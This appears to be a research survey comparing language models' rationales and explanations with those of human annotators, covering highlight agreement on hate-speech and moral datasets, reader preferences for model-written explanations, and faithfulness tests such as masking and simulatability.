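Hate speech is a common test case because moderators have to justify their decisions and people disagree about it. The best-known dataset, HateXplain, has about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, each labelled and highlighted by three crowdworkers. *Disagreeing Rationales* reports their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for any number of annotators. Alpha was 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for highlights. In a Portuguese dataset of Instagram comments about politicians, two experts reached 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for highlights.

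People who disagree about the label may still mark the same words. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) looked at HateXplain posts where the workers were split between "hateful" and "offensive". The average intersection-over-union of the marked words was 0.59 for pairs of workers who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label, not a significant difference. Some pairs marked identical words but chose different labels.

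GPT-3.5 seems to do about as well on the same dataset. In *Towards Interpretable Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Model-extracted Rationales*, Nirmal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) report an intersection-over-union of 0.60 between GPT-3.5's highlights and the human ones. This is not evidence of human-level agreement, because they first removed very common words such as "the", and Muhumuza's pairs come only from contested posts. The prompt also asked for lists of derogatory words and swear words, which steered the model towards the kinds of words people mark in hateful posts.

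Nirmal and colleagues also report an overlap score of 0.99, which is the number of shared words divided by the length of the shorter highlight. Taken at face value, one side's highlight almost always contained the other's and was about two-thirds longer. In one of their examples, the annotators highlighted words that the model did not, including "prominently", which has little to do with hate. The researchers suggest that the model's highlights might be better training material in such cases.

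Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) found weaker results on *X-MuTeST*, a benchmark of posts in Telugu, Hindi and English. They asked three models which words make a post hateful, without giving the models any examples. The table gives each model's F1. The first column of numbers is the average highlight length divided by the average post length, which is roughly the F1 that randomly chosen words would get.

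| Language | Share of words marked by people | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Mistral-24.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Hindi | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| English | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The highest F1 in the table, 0.52 in Telugu, is probably one of the least impressive, because Telugu posts averaged only six or seven words and people marked about three of them. Picking words at random would have scored nearly as well, and better than GPT-4o and Mistral. In Hindi and English, where posts averaged about 19 words, an F1 of 0.4 is clearly above chance. Rehman and colleagues suspect that converting the Telugu posts from Latin into Telugu script introduced errors that hurt the models' performance.

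One Hindi post translates as "Whoever feels offended, let them comment, dogs are allowed to bark." People highlighted the phrases for feeling offended, dogs and barking, all of which are insulting in Hindi, but the models highlighted only "dogs". Rehman and colleagues attribute this to models missing the cultural side of less widely used languages.

Agreement among the human annotators in this benchmark was between 61% and 80% in the first rounds, so the researchers gave them more guidance and had them annotate the posts again. They then agreed very well, with a kappa of 0.81 to 0.85. The annotators therefore learned a shared convention about what to mark, which the models never saw.

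Models can learn such conventions from examples. Rehman and colleagues' system, built around a much smaller model trained on the human highlights, scored 0.51 in English, above all three large models. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, small models trained on human highlights reached an F1 of up to 0.68 on HateXplain and 0.75 on the Portuguese comments.

The lowest agreement comes from *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025), in which people sorted tweets in four languages by moral theme, such as harm, cheating or betrayal, and marked the words behind each choice. Their instructions were to mark the smallest piece of text that conveyed the moral sentiment. Two Portuguese annotators reached an average similarity of 0.63 after a round of discussion improved their scores. GPT-4o's overlap with the human highlights in Portuguese was as low as 0.10, and the models' highlights were much longer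 than people's.

Length alone could produce a score that low, because a highlight that contains all of the person's words but is ten times as long has an intersection-over-union of 0.10. But length probably isn't the whole explanation. The models were also poor at choosing the moral theme, with an F1 below 0.35, and a model that chooses the wrong theme will tend to highlight the wrong words.

### What about newer models?

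As of early December 2026, no one has published a comparison of people's highlights with those of GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. The closest is *From Triage to Impact* (Kalhor, Kamandloo and colleagues, 2026), a study of Persian hate speech that used Gemini 3.5 Flash. The model marked the words that revealed each post's target, its tactic (such as dehumanisation) and the moral values it appealed to. Two students did the same for a sample of 100 posts without seeing the model's answers, and one of the researchers settled their disagreements to create a reference.

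| Words that reveal | Similarity between the two students | Similarity between Gemini 3.5 Flash and the reference |
|---|---|---|
| The target | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| The tactic | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| The moral values | 0.76 | 0.82 |

These are intersection-over-union scores, and they are far higher than GPT-4o's in *MFTCXplain*, which also covered Persian and moral themes. The model agreed with the settled reference more closely than the students agreed with each other, but as with majority highlights, this doesn't make it better than a person. The students and the model worked from the same prompt, which gave them the same definitions and output format. The study suggests that a recent model can closely match people's highlights when both follow the same instructions, but the sample is small and covers one language.

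Kalhor and colleagues then compared highlights from Grok 4.6, GPT-5.2, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Gemini's highlights instead of people's. Similarity ranged from 0.50 to 0.75 for targets and tactics, and from 0.41 to 0.56 for moral values. These scores mostly measure agreement with Gemini, but they show that strong models can differ from one another about as much as models differed from people in older studies.

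*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compares four newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, with human annotators on a related task, marking the errors in a translation. Human annotations still agreed significantly more with each other than with the models' annotations on every measure of the marked passages.

### What raises or lowers agreement?

Clear keywords make agreement easier for people as well as models. In *LIME-LLM*, two annotators checked highlights produced by a model. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.84 on the sentiment of film reviews and 0.64 on whether a sentence is grammatical. The paper's explanation is that words like "excellent" and "terrible" clearly signal sentiment, while grammar is subtler.

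This pattern is less regular for models. In *Learning to Explain* (2026), GPT-3.5 matched human highlights better on sentiment than on grammar (an F1 of 0.60 against 0.37), but Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched them better on grammar (0.81 against 0.69). Each task had only 30 example sentences, so the exact figures mean little. Still, a subtle task may stop being a problem once a model is good enough at it.

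Brandl and Eberle concluded that agreement depends heavily on text length and task complexity. In a long article, a model is more likely to highlight good evidence that the person didn't mark. But length and difficulty are hard to separate, because the film reviews in their study were both short and easy. Length also can't fully explain agreement, because GPT-4 Turbo's highlights matched people's less closely on the e-SNLI sentence pairs than on the medical biographies, which are longer.

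The effect of language is also unclear. The Telugu results look poor mainly after adjusting for how many words people marked, and the script conversion may be partly responsible. Gemini 3.5 Flash did well in Persian, which also has relatively little training data. No study here used the same texts, annotators and instructions in several languages, which would be needed to isolate the effect.

Detailed instructions can improve a model's annotations. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had models mark factual errors in short texts such as weather forecasts, using the guidelines given to human annotators. Without the detailed guidelines, Llama 3.3's F1 fell from 0.20 to 0.11 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.25 to 0.20. Asking the models to give a reason for each mark made little difference.

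Kasner and colleagues found only moderate overall agreement between models and people across three tasks, which included finding propaganda techniques in news articles averaging 914 words. Asking Llama 3.3 to think step by step lowered its F1 to 0.09. It marked 0.8 passages per text instead of 2.4, because it left an error unmarked whenever its reasoning included an argument against marking it. A prompt can therefore lower agreement by making a model mark too little as well as too much.

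### Do readers trust people's highlights more?

Differences in word overlap may not matter much to readers. In *Trust and Usefulness of Extractive Rationales* (2025), a Radboud University thesis, 211 participants saw tweets classified by whether they were about a disaster, with highlights from either people or a language model. The two groups did not differ significantly in trust or distrust. Both thought the highlights fitted the labels fairly well and found them moderately useful.

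The study had only about a hundred people per group, so it could have missed a small difference. Each participant also saw only one kind of highlight, and might have noticed more if they had seen both kinds side by side.

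## How do explanations written by models differ from those written by people?

Written explanations can differ in more ways than highlights can. They can include outside knowledge, discuss the labels the writer rejected, or make a single point at length. When readers compare a model's explanation with a crowdworker's, they often prefer the model's, which tends to be clearer, longer and more specific. Taken together, though, people's explanations cover a wider range of reasons than models' do. These results depend a lot on who wrote the human explanations and what instructions they were given.

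### Which explanations do readers prefer?

*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) compared crowdworkers' explanations with those of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Each prompt contained 8 to 24 examples with explanations, followed by a new item and its correct label for GPT-3 to explain. For 250 items per dataset, three crowdworkers per item saw GPT-3's explanation next to a human explanation of the same label and chose the better one or called a tie.

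The three datasets were e-SNLI, CoS-E and ECQA. The last two contain explanations of the answers to the same multiple-choice questions about everyday life, so the answer takes the place of a label. The researchers ran the comparison once with crowdworkers' explanations as the examples in the prompt and once with explanations they wrote themselves.

| Human explanations from | Examples in the prompt written by | Preferred the human one | Tie | Preferred GPT-3's |
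|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | Crowdworkers | 20.3% | 34.9% | 44.8% |
| CoS-E | Researchers | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% |
| ECQA | Crowdworkers | 52.7% | 12.9% | 34.4% |
| ECQA | Researchers | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% |
| e-SNLI | Crowdworkers | 63.6% | 11.6% | 24.8% |
| e-SNLI | Researchers | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% |

With the researchers' examples, workers preferred GPT-3's explanations to CoS-E's 79% of the time, but to ECQA's only 46% of the time on the same questions. The difference comes from the human explanations, many of which are ungrammatical or empty in CoS-E. For a question about what results from applying for a job, the CoS-E explanation is "being employed applying for job". ECQA was designed to fix such problems, and its explanation says that an interview follows the application and leads to employment.

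GPT-3 wrote "Applying for a job can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome." All three workers preferred this to the CoS-E explanation. Two of the three also preferred it to the ECQA explanation, even though only the ECQA explanation describes how an application leads to a job.

GPT-3's explanations also depended on human writing, because the model imitated the examples in its prompt. When those examples came from CoS-E, GPT-3 copied a misspelled phrase that recurs in that dataset, about rivers that "flow trough" valleys. Better examples raised GPT-3's share of the votes on all three datasets. A finding that people prefer a model's explanations therefore means little unless we know which human explanations they saw and what was in the prompt.

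Wiegreffe and colleagues also had workers rate each explanation separately, on scales from −1 to 1. GPT-3's explanations scored higher than the crowdworkers' on grammar. They scored lower on adding new information, averaging 0.1 on both tasks, against 0.6 for ECQA and 0.2 for e-SNLI. They also scored lower on supporting the label, with a slightly negative average (−0.1) on natural language inference.

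An explanation can fail to support its label even when the label is available to the model. In one pair labeled "contradiction", an officer is standing beside a large structure in the premise and enjoying coffee in a shop in the hypothesis. GPT-3's most likely explanation was that the officer in uniform is "not necessarily an officer enjoying coffee in a shop", which is a reason to label the pair "neutral".

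Workers' overall acceptance of an explanation was barely correlated with new information (0.05). It was somewhat more correlated with grammar (0.31) and label support (0.22). This fits the job example, where most workers preferred a well-written sentence that contained almost no information.

Selecting the best of several explanations reduced some of GPT-3's weaknesses. The researchers had GPT-3 write five explanations per item and trained a smaller model on workers' judgements to pick the best one. The selected explanations added more new information and supported the label better. GPT-3's share of the votes rose from 46% to 70% in comparisons with ECQA explanations, but only from 41% to 43% in comparisons with e-SNLI explanations.

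*Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2023) found a similar result for hate speech, with a different kind of human text. The researchers took 795 tweets that an existing dataset labels as implicitly hateful, meaning that they express hatred indirectly, and asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT whether each was hateful and why, in one sentence. For a sample of 100 tweets, crowdworkers rated either ChatGPT's explanation or the human one on seven-point scales. ChatGPT's explanations were rated clearer (5.39 against 4.68), but the two kinds did not differ significantly in how informative they were.

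In the human texts, annotators stated what each tweet implies without explaining how the tweet conveys it. For example, the human "explanation" of one tweet is "non-white people are enemies". A model's full sentence addressed to a reader should be clearer than that. It is more surprising that workers found the short human statements about as informative as the model's explanations.

### Do explanations deal with the rejected labels?

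Justifying one label well may also require explaining why the others are wrong. ECQA's writers had to do this for every question, and *Characterizing Large Language Models as Rationalizers of Knowledge-intensive Tasks* (Mishra, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-3.5 do it as well, for answers that a separate system had chosen. The prompt included five examples written by the researchers, each with one part on why the answer is right and another on why the other options are wrong. It also included relevant facts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, such as that waiters present bills.

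Three crowdworkers per question compared GPT-3.5's explanations with ECQA's human-written ones for 250 questions that the system had answered correctly. They preferred GPT-3.5's explanations 67.2% of the time and the human ones 37.8% of the time. These figures add up to 105%, so one of them is probably a misprint, but either way the workers preferred GPT-3.5's explanations more often.

GPT-3's explanations won only 46% of the votes against the same human dataset before the selection step. GPT-3.5's improvement could come from the newer model, the ConceptNet facts or the part about rejected answers, and the study doesn't separate these. Workers rated GPT-3.5's explanations above the human ones on new information and on how convincingly they ruled out the other options, which suggests that the facts and the part about rejected answers helped. Workers also found GPT-3.5's explanations more repetitive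 than the human ones.

The workers preferred GPT-3.5's explanations on average, but their agreement was close to chance, which makes these ratings unreliable. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.13 for the overall preference and between −0.04 and 0.15 for the individual qualities. When other workers rated GPT-3.5's explanations for these questions without a human one beside them, they gave neutral to slightly negative ratings for new information.

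Whether readers value an explanation of why the other answers are wrong also depends on what the study asks them. Workers in the GPT-3 study often marked ECQA's explanations as containing too much information. Wiegreffe and colleagues suspect this was because their ratings did not cover how well an explanation ruled out the other answers. Mishra and colleagues did ask about this.

Models also readily explain labels that people reject. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) started from 500 sentence pairs for which four experts had explained whichever labels they thought were right. On average, the experts explained 1.76 of the three possible labels per pair. The researchers then asked four open-weight models to give every distinct reason for each label, or none if there was no reasonable one. Three of the models explained all three labels, and the fourth explained 2.87 on average.

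The comparison between models and experts isn't quite fair, since nobody asked the experts to argue for labels they had rejected. Still, the models could decline to do so and hardly ever did. A model's ability to give a plausible reason for a label is therefore weak evidence that the label is right.

### Are the longer explanations more informative?

In the same study, the experts' explanations averaged 13.9 words, while the models' averaged between 16.2 and 22.4, or 17% to 61% longer. The models also wrote more explanations per label, averaging 2.6 to 5.9 compared with the experts' 2.2.

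Some of this extra text seems to repeat points in different words, even though the prompt told the models not to repeat themselves. For three of the four models, explanations by the same model shared fewer three-word sequences with one another than the experts' explanations did, but were at least as close in meaning, judging by their embeddings.

Models' explanations can be more detailed than people's. *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026) isn't about classification, but it measures, on a five-level scale, how specific explanations are when they describe how the scene in an image could lead to an unlikely outcome. Models' explanations averaged 3.46 and people's 2.29. About 71% of the human explanations were at the two lowest levels, compared with 9% of the models'. When GPT-4o rewrote the human explanations, their average rose to 3.63.

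A specific explanation is easier to check than a vague one, but its details may still be wrong or irrelevant to the label. The human explanations in that study were also more diverse, so the researchers had GPT-4o edit them rather than replace them.

### Do models and people use the same kinds of reasons?

The difference in range is clearest in moral judgements. Users of a Reddit forum describe a personal dilemma, and others reply with a verdict on the poster's behaviour and a reason for it. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 51,776 such replies to 1,618 dilemmas and had language models write the same number of verdicts with reasons. They used a classifier to find the moral values in each reason and sorted these values into 60 groups.

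The ten most common values in the models' reasons made up 81.6% of all mentions, compared with 35.2% for the ten most common in people's reasons. Nine values were on both lists. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The models gave reasons that people commonly give, and seldom the rarer ones. The gap was widest for dilemmas where people disagreed about the verdict, which is where a reason the reader hadn't thought of is most useful.

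However, people replied to the original posts describing the dilemmas, while the models saw more abstract versions. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each post so that the models wouldn't recognise it from their training data. Some of the rarer human reasons may have come from details that the retelling left out.

People also rely heavily on general knowledge. *LiTEx* sorted e-SNLI explanations into eight categories, and the largest, with roughly 31% of explanations, was reasoning from social norms and typical causes and effects. GPT-3.5 did a different task with facts from a database in its prompt, and 80% of its explanations contained at least one statement based on outside knowledge. Because of these differences, the two percentages can't be used to judge whether people or models use more background knowledge.

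Model and human explanations differ in another way when the right label depends on who is speaking. In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) studied sentences that may be ableist towards autistic people, that is, sentences that demean them or treat them as inferior. Two autistic graduate students labelled sentences and justified 52 of their labels. Six of the researchers then compared such justifications with 100 explanations from four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

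The students considered who was speaking, what the speaker meant and how the sentence might affect autistic people. The models mostly reacted to particular words. They often labelled "aspie" as ableist even when autistic people used it to describe themselves. They also failed to flag sentences that describe autism as a deficit or an illness, even with 58 examples in which people had labelled such language as ableist.

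In one sentence, a speaker says they are low on the autism scale and therefore "basically normal". The human annotators objected to the suggestion that being more autistic means being less normal, while Mistral's explanation treated the word "normal" as positive. Another sentence compares talking to non-autistic people to playing chess with a colour the speaker can't see. Gemma-2's explanation, "Figurative language, not harmful", is correct, but DeepSeek's, "Normalizes autism by comparing it to invisibility", makes little sense.

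The prompt asked for explanations of under five words, which left little room to discuss a speaker's intent and could make the models look more dependent on keywords than they were. The limit doesn't explain their labels, though, which followed the same pattern. When the models labelled the sentences again with a slightly different set of options, they gave a different label or reason for 20% of the sentences the researchers checked. These were small models even for 2025, so the result may not hold for current ones.

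### When do the label and the reason match?

A model and a person may agree on a label for the same reason or for different reasons. They may also disagree on the label while the model gives a fluent reason for its choice. The table shows one real example of each case, with the reasons shortened. The examples come, in order, from Mishra and colleagues, Wiegreffe and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues.

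| Match | Item | Person's reason | Model's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label, same reason | What should a bean bag chair sit on? Both explain "floor". | People generally put this kind of seat on the floor. | The floor is the most common place for one. |
| Same label, different reason | A man wearing an oven mitt is about to cook meat. Is he cooking something to eat? Both explain "entailment". | Meat is a food, and the oven mitt implies cooking. | People usually cook to prepare food. |
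| Different label, fluent reason | A post asks whether identitarianism, a far-right ideology, has a better future than the "alt right" label. The dataset label is "hateful", and the model answers "no". | The post implies that non-white people are enemies. | The post compares two ideologies and asks for opinions, without promoting hate. |

The bean bag explanations make the same point, but GPT-3.5 uses 53 words and the person uses 34. Much of the difference comes from GPT-3.5's list of other places where the chair could be.

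In the oven mitt example, the person relies on details of the scene, while GPT-3 states a general rule about cooking and mentions neither the meat nor the mitt. Both reasons are sound, and two of three workers preferred GPT-3's. GPT-3 could not choose the label, so the agreement on "entailment" is not evidence that it would have classified the pair correctly.

Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT three times whether a post about identitarianism was hateful and got three different answers. In one, ChatGPT called the post hateful because it promotes a white-centred future. In another, it judged the post not hateful because the post only asks for opinions. In the third, it called the case unclear because the post mentions a racist group but contains no hateful content. Each reason reads well, and a reader who saw only one would not know about the other two.

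If shared reasons led to shared labels, a model's reasons should be more similar to a person's when the two agree on the label. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) offers a small test of this, with essay scores from 0 to 6 as the labels. Seven models and a certified rater scored 30 short texts by college students learning Chinese and gave reasons for their scores. The researchers compared the reasons by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Score agreement in the table is a version of kappa that counts large differences more heavily.

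| Model | Score agreement with the rater | Similarity of reasons, same score | Similarity of reasons, one point apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.58 (one essay) |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

For six of the seven models, the reasons were slightly more similar to the rater's when the scores were one point apart than when they matched. These results don't support the conclusion in the paper's discussion that reasons were consistently more similar when the scores matched. GPT-4o agreed best with the rater's scores but gave some of the least similar reasons. For essays on which the scores matched, o1 gave the most similar reasons, although it agreed much less on scores overall.

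Most of these averages cover only 10 to 19 essays, so the small differences between the columns mean little. The scoring guide may explain why matching scores made no visible difference. Everyone had to judge how well the student completed the task, how coherent the text was and how good the language was, so all the reasons cover similar ground. Two raters can notice the same grammar mistakes and still disagree about whether the essay deserves a 3 or a 4.

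When a model and the dataset disagree on a label, the model isn't always wrong. ChatGPT did not call 159 of the 795 tweets hateful, and Huang and colleagues asked crowdworkers about those tweets, scoring answers as 1 for hateful, −1 for not hateful and 0 for not sure. When workers saw only the tweet, they tended to agree with ChatGPT, with an average score of −0.41. The average was −0.52 when they saw the tweet with ChatGPT's explanation, and 0.29 when they saw it with the human statement of what the tweet implied.

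Huang and colleagues conclude that the human texts were less convincing than ChatGPT's, because the average rating was 0.29 with the human texts and −0.52 with ChatGPT's, which is further from zero. But the annotators' short, blunt statements about these tweets moved the average by 0.70 and reversed the verdict, whereas ChatGPT's clearer explanations moved it by 0.11. The paper reports this smaller shift as highly significant, but the test statistic it gives is too large for a difference of that size on this scale, so the shift may be noise. ChatGPT's explanations also had less room to move the average, since most workers already agreed with ChatGPT.

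The wording of a model's explanation may give clues that its label is wrong. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) compares models' explanations with the words that simple, transparent classifiers rely on to label news articles, film reviews and encyclopedia topics. Explanations for correct labels mostly mentioned words that pointed to the label, while those for wrong labels mentioned more words that pointed away from it.

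## Does agreement with people show how the model reached its label?

Agreement with people is weak evidence of how a model reached its label, since the words that both chose may not have affected the label. Researchers test which words mattered by changing the text and checking whether the label changes. Models' rationales often contain some of the words that affected the label, but two studies have conflicting results on whether attribution methods find more of them.

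### The masking test

The usual test for highlights is to hide the words that a rationale names:

1. The model labels a text, and the researcher records the probability of that label.
2. The researcher replaces the words in the rationale with a placeholder.
3. The model labels the altered text in a new session.
4. The researcher compares the two results.

If the label depended on those words, it should change or at least become less probable. The drop in probability is

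drop = p(label | full text) − p(label | masked text)

where "label" is the one the model gave to the full text.

This section uses the invented film review from earlier as an example: "The plot is thin and jokes rarely land, but the two leads are so charming that I never really minded." The probabilities below are also invented.

| Words masked | Probability of "positive" | Drop | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
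| None | 0.90 | | Positive |
| Six random words | 0.85 | 0.05 | Positive |
| Person's highlight: "leads are so charming" | 0.60 | 0.30 | Positive |
| Model's highlight: "are so charming", "never really minded" | 0.35 | 0.55 | Negative |

Some studies report the flip rate, the share of texts whose label changes when the highlighted words are removed. Here, removing the words the person highlighted doesn't change the label, because "never really minded" still supports it. The highlighted words clearly mattered, so an unchanged label doesn't prove that the removed words played no part.

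The model's highlight also has an advantage on the masking test because it hides six words instead of four. Hiding more words tends to raise the masking score, even though a longer highlight tends to overlap less with a person's. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) point out in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* that a model could pass unfairly by listing very many words, so in most of their tests they compare only rationales of the same length.

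### Two studies with opposite results

Fayyaz and colleagues masked as many words in each text as the person had highlighted and measured how often the model's label flipped. At first the test hardly worked on e-SNLI's sentence pairs, because the untrained models gave most pairs the same label. Masking every word flipped none of Mistral-7B's or Llama-2-7B's labels. The researchers therefore repeated the test after training the models on each task. The table shows the results for e-SNLI after training and for the medical biographies before training, since the models were already 83% to 90% accurate on the biographies.

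| Words masked | e-SNLI, after training: Mistral / Llama-2 / Llama-3 | Biographies, before training: Mistral / Llama-2 / Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prompted highlight | 16% / 33% / 22% | 19% / 21% / 37% |
| Best attribution method | 50% / 47% / 46% | 30% / 37% / 29% |
| Random words | 27% / 27% / 28% | 6% / 16% / 5% |
| Person's highlight | 50% / 50% / 51% | 44% / 50% / 41% |
| All words | 69% / 57% / 81% | 100% / 71% / 68% |

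After training, the best attribution method beat the prompted highlight in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On e-SNLI, the prompted highlights of two models did worse than random words. This may be partly because models didn't always return the requested number of words, which left fewer words to mask.

Brandl and Eberle came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They masked more and more of each text and tracked the probability of the correct answer minus that of the other answer. In the film review, masking the model's highlight would take this difference from 0.80 (0.90 − 0.10) to −0.30 (0.35 − 0.65). The difference fell most steeply when they masked words from the models' self-explanations, especially over the first 5% to 10% of the text. By this measure, self-explanations were at least as faithful as human highlights and better than attribution methods at identifying the first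 few decisive words.

### Why do the results differ?

The biggest reason is probably the order in which Brandl and Eberle masked the words. Highlighted words have no ranking, so Brandl and Eberle ranked them by repeatedly finding the words whose removal lowered the probability difference most (one at a time in film reviews, three at a time in news articles). They then scored the ranking by how fast the same difference fell.

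Suppose masking "charming" alone lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.25, "minded" by 0.15, "never" by 0.10 and "so" by 0.05, while "are" and "really" have no effect. This procedure always masks "charming" first, for a drop of 0.25. Picking the first word at random from the same highlight would give an average drop of 0.09. Longer highlights also have an advantage because they offer more words to choose from.

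Human highlights got the same help, but attribution methods relied on their own rankings. When Brandl and Eberle masked the self-explanations' words in random order, the sharp early fall disappeared. Their result therefore shows that self-explanations contain decisive words, but not that models can identify which ones are decisive.

Formatting also put the attribution methods at a disadvantage. In the news articles, formatting made up 6% to 33% of their top picks, depending on the model, compared with 1% to 3% for human highlights and self-explanations. If a method ranks the marker at the start of the input first and "charming" second, removing its first pick takes away no evidence. Fayyaz and colleagues seem to have masked only words in the text, which would avoid this problem.

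The studies treated misclassified texts differently, but this is a less likely explanation. Fayyaz and colleagues kept every text, and argue that leaving out misclassified ones, as Brandl and Eberle did, can remove more than half of a dataset. The exclusion matters a lot for models with near-chance accuracy, but attribution still did better after training made the models much more accurate.

The extra training may explain some of the difference. The closest match to Brandl and Eberle's setup is the models' results on the biographies before that training, since they were already accurate. In those results, Llama-3's prompted highlights beat attribution, 37% to 29%. After training, attribution was ahead, 19% to 16%, a gap of about three biographies. But for Mistral and Llama-2, attribution was ahead both before and after training. The two studies also used different versions of Llama 3 and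 Mistral, and different attribution methods.

Fayyaz and colleagues' comparison is the better guide to which method finds more of the decisive words, because every method had to pick the same number of words and got no help ranking them. But it covers only small models, and the differences outside e-SNLI were often just a few percentage points.

They also found that, after training, masking the person's highlight flipped more labels than masking the model's own highlight in all nine combinations. The people who marked those words knew nothing about these models, so the trained models must depend largely on words that people also consider important.

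Highlights that agree better with people's aren't always more faithful. On the biographies, the trained Llama-3's prompted highlights were closer to people's than those of the attribution method Input×Gradient (an F1 of 0.60 against 0.47), yet they flipped slightly fewer labels. On e-SNLI, Input×Gradient's highlights were closer to people's and also flipped more labels.

### Can masking be trusted?

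Masking produces unnatural text, and a model may react to the gaps as well as to the missing words. Before training, masking random words in the FEVER fact-checking dataset flipped 12% of Mistral's labels, while masking all the words flipped only 2%. If only the missing information mattered, masking all the words should have flipped more labels.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that masking tests are unsuitable for self-explanations because they assume that similar texts get similar treatment and that each word contributes independently. A language model may change its label because of a missing comma, or give a different label when run again on the same text. It may also use general knowledge instead when the evidence is missing. Brandl and Eberle's results on long articles suggest that words interact. As they masked more words, the probability difference first fell and then recovered,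 possibly because removing one phrase changed the meaning of others.

Deleting a rationale may change the label just because the text is damaged. Comparing this with deleting the same number of random words partly controls for that effect, since both versions of the text have gaps. If deleting the rationale flips far more labels, the result is unlikely to be just an effect of damaged text, but low scores are harder to interpret.

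### Do rationales help predict the model's other labels?

Masking also doesn't work for free-text rationales, which may contain words that aren't in the input. Researchers can instead check whether a rationale helps someone predict how the model will label other texts, a property called simulatability. For example, if a model's rationale for diagnosing heart disease is the patient's age, a reader should expect a different answer for a much younger patient who is otherwise the same.

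Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. A model gave a yes-or-no answer to the first case and explained it. Five other models then predicted its answer to the second case, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

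gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The models' gains were between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations helped. The gains could not have reached 100%, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was 36%, and even a perfect predictor would have reached only 78%.

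Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, though, whether or not it reflects what the model did. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Gains fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For GPT-5 models, for example, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models. Models' explanations seem to contain some information about their own decisions that other models can't supply, but about nine-tenths of the benefit came from reasons that another model could have given.

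Some explanations made predictions worse. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a car could go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, with equal numbers, it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle sounds reasonable, but a reader who believed it would have wrongly predicted that the model would go straight again. Explanations were least useful on the moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes.

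Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used the same idea to compare self-explanations with attribution results put into words. Their task was question answering, not classification. Three small open models answered one question about a Wikipedia passage, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions.

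| Explanation given to the predictor | Gain in percentage points, across the three models |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, written before the answer | 18 to 24 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 10 to 17 |
| The same, plus the most influential words | 8 to 9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| Attribution result, rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 2 |
| Most influential words only | −1 to 1 |

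Explanations written after the answer, which are the closest to the self-explanations discussed so far, helped much less than pointing to a sentence. Fluent wording didn't help, and extra length helped only when it added new evidence. Adding influential words to the top sentence lowered the average gain from 14 points to 9, while adding a second and third sentence raised it to 17.

Step-by-step reasoning may have scored high partly because it mentions facts that answer the second question directly. Llama-3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by 18 on average. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage, which is weak evidence of how Llama-3 in particular reached its answer.

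In both studies the predictors were language models, so the results don't show how well people would do with the same explanations.

### When does a rationale explain a decision?

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* argues that when models account for people's decisions, researchers often give them more credit than the evidence supports. By the paper's standard, a model earns credit for prediction if it predicts what people choose, and for rationale generation if it gives plausible reasons for the choice. Credit for explanation requires evidence that the model's account identifies what actually produced or shaped the decision.

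The paper's main example is people choosing between gambles. A model may predict their choices well and generate the explanation that they were avoiding losses. But a general dislike of risk would lead to many of the same choices. Researchers could test the explanation by changing the starting point from which people count gains and losses, or by using gambles where avoiding losses and disliking risk would lead to different choices.

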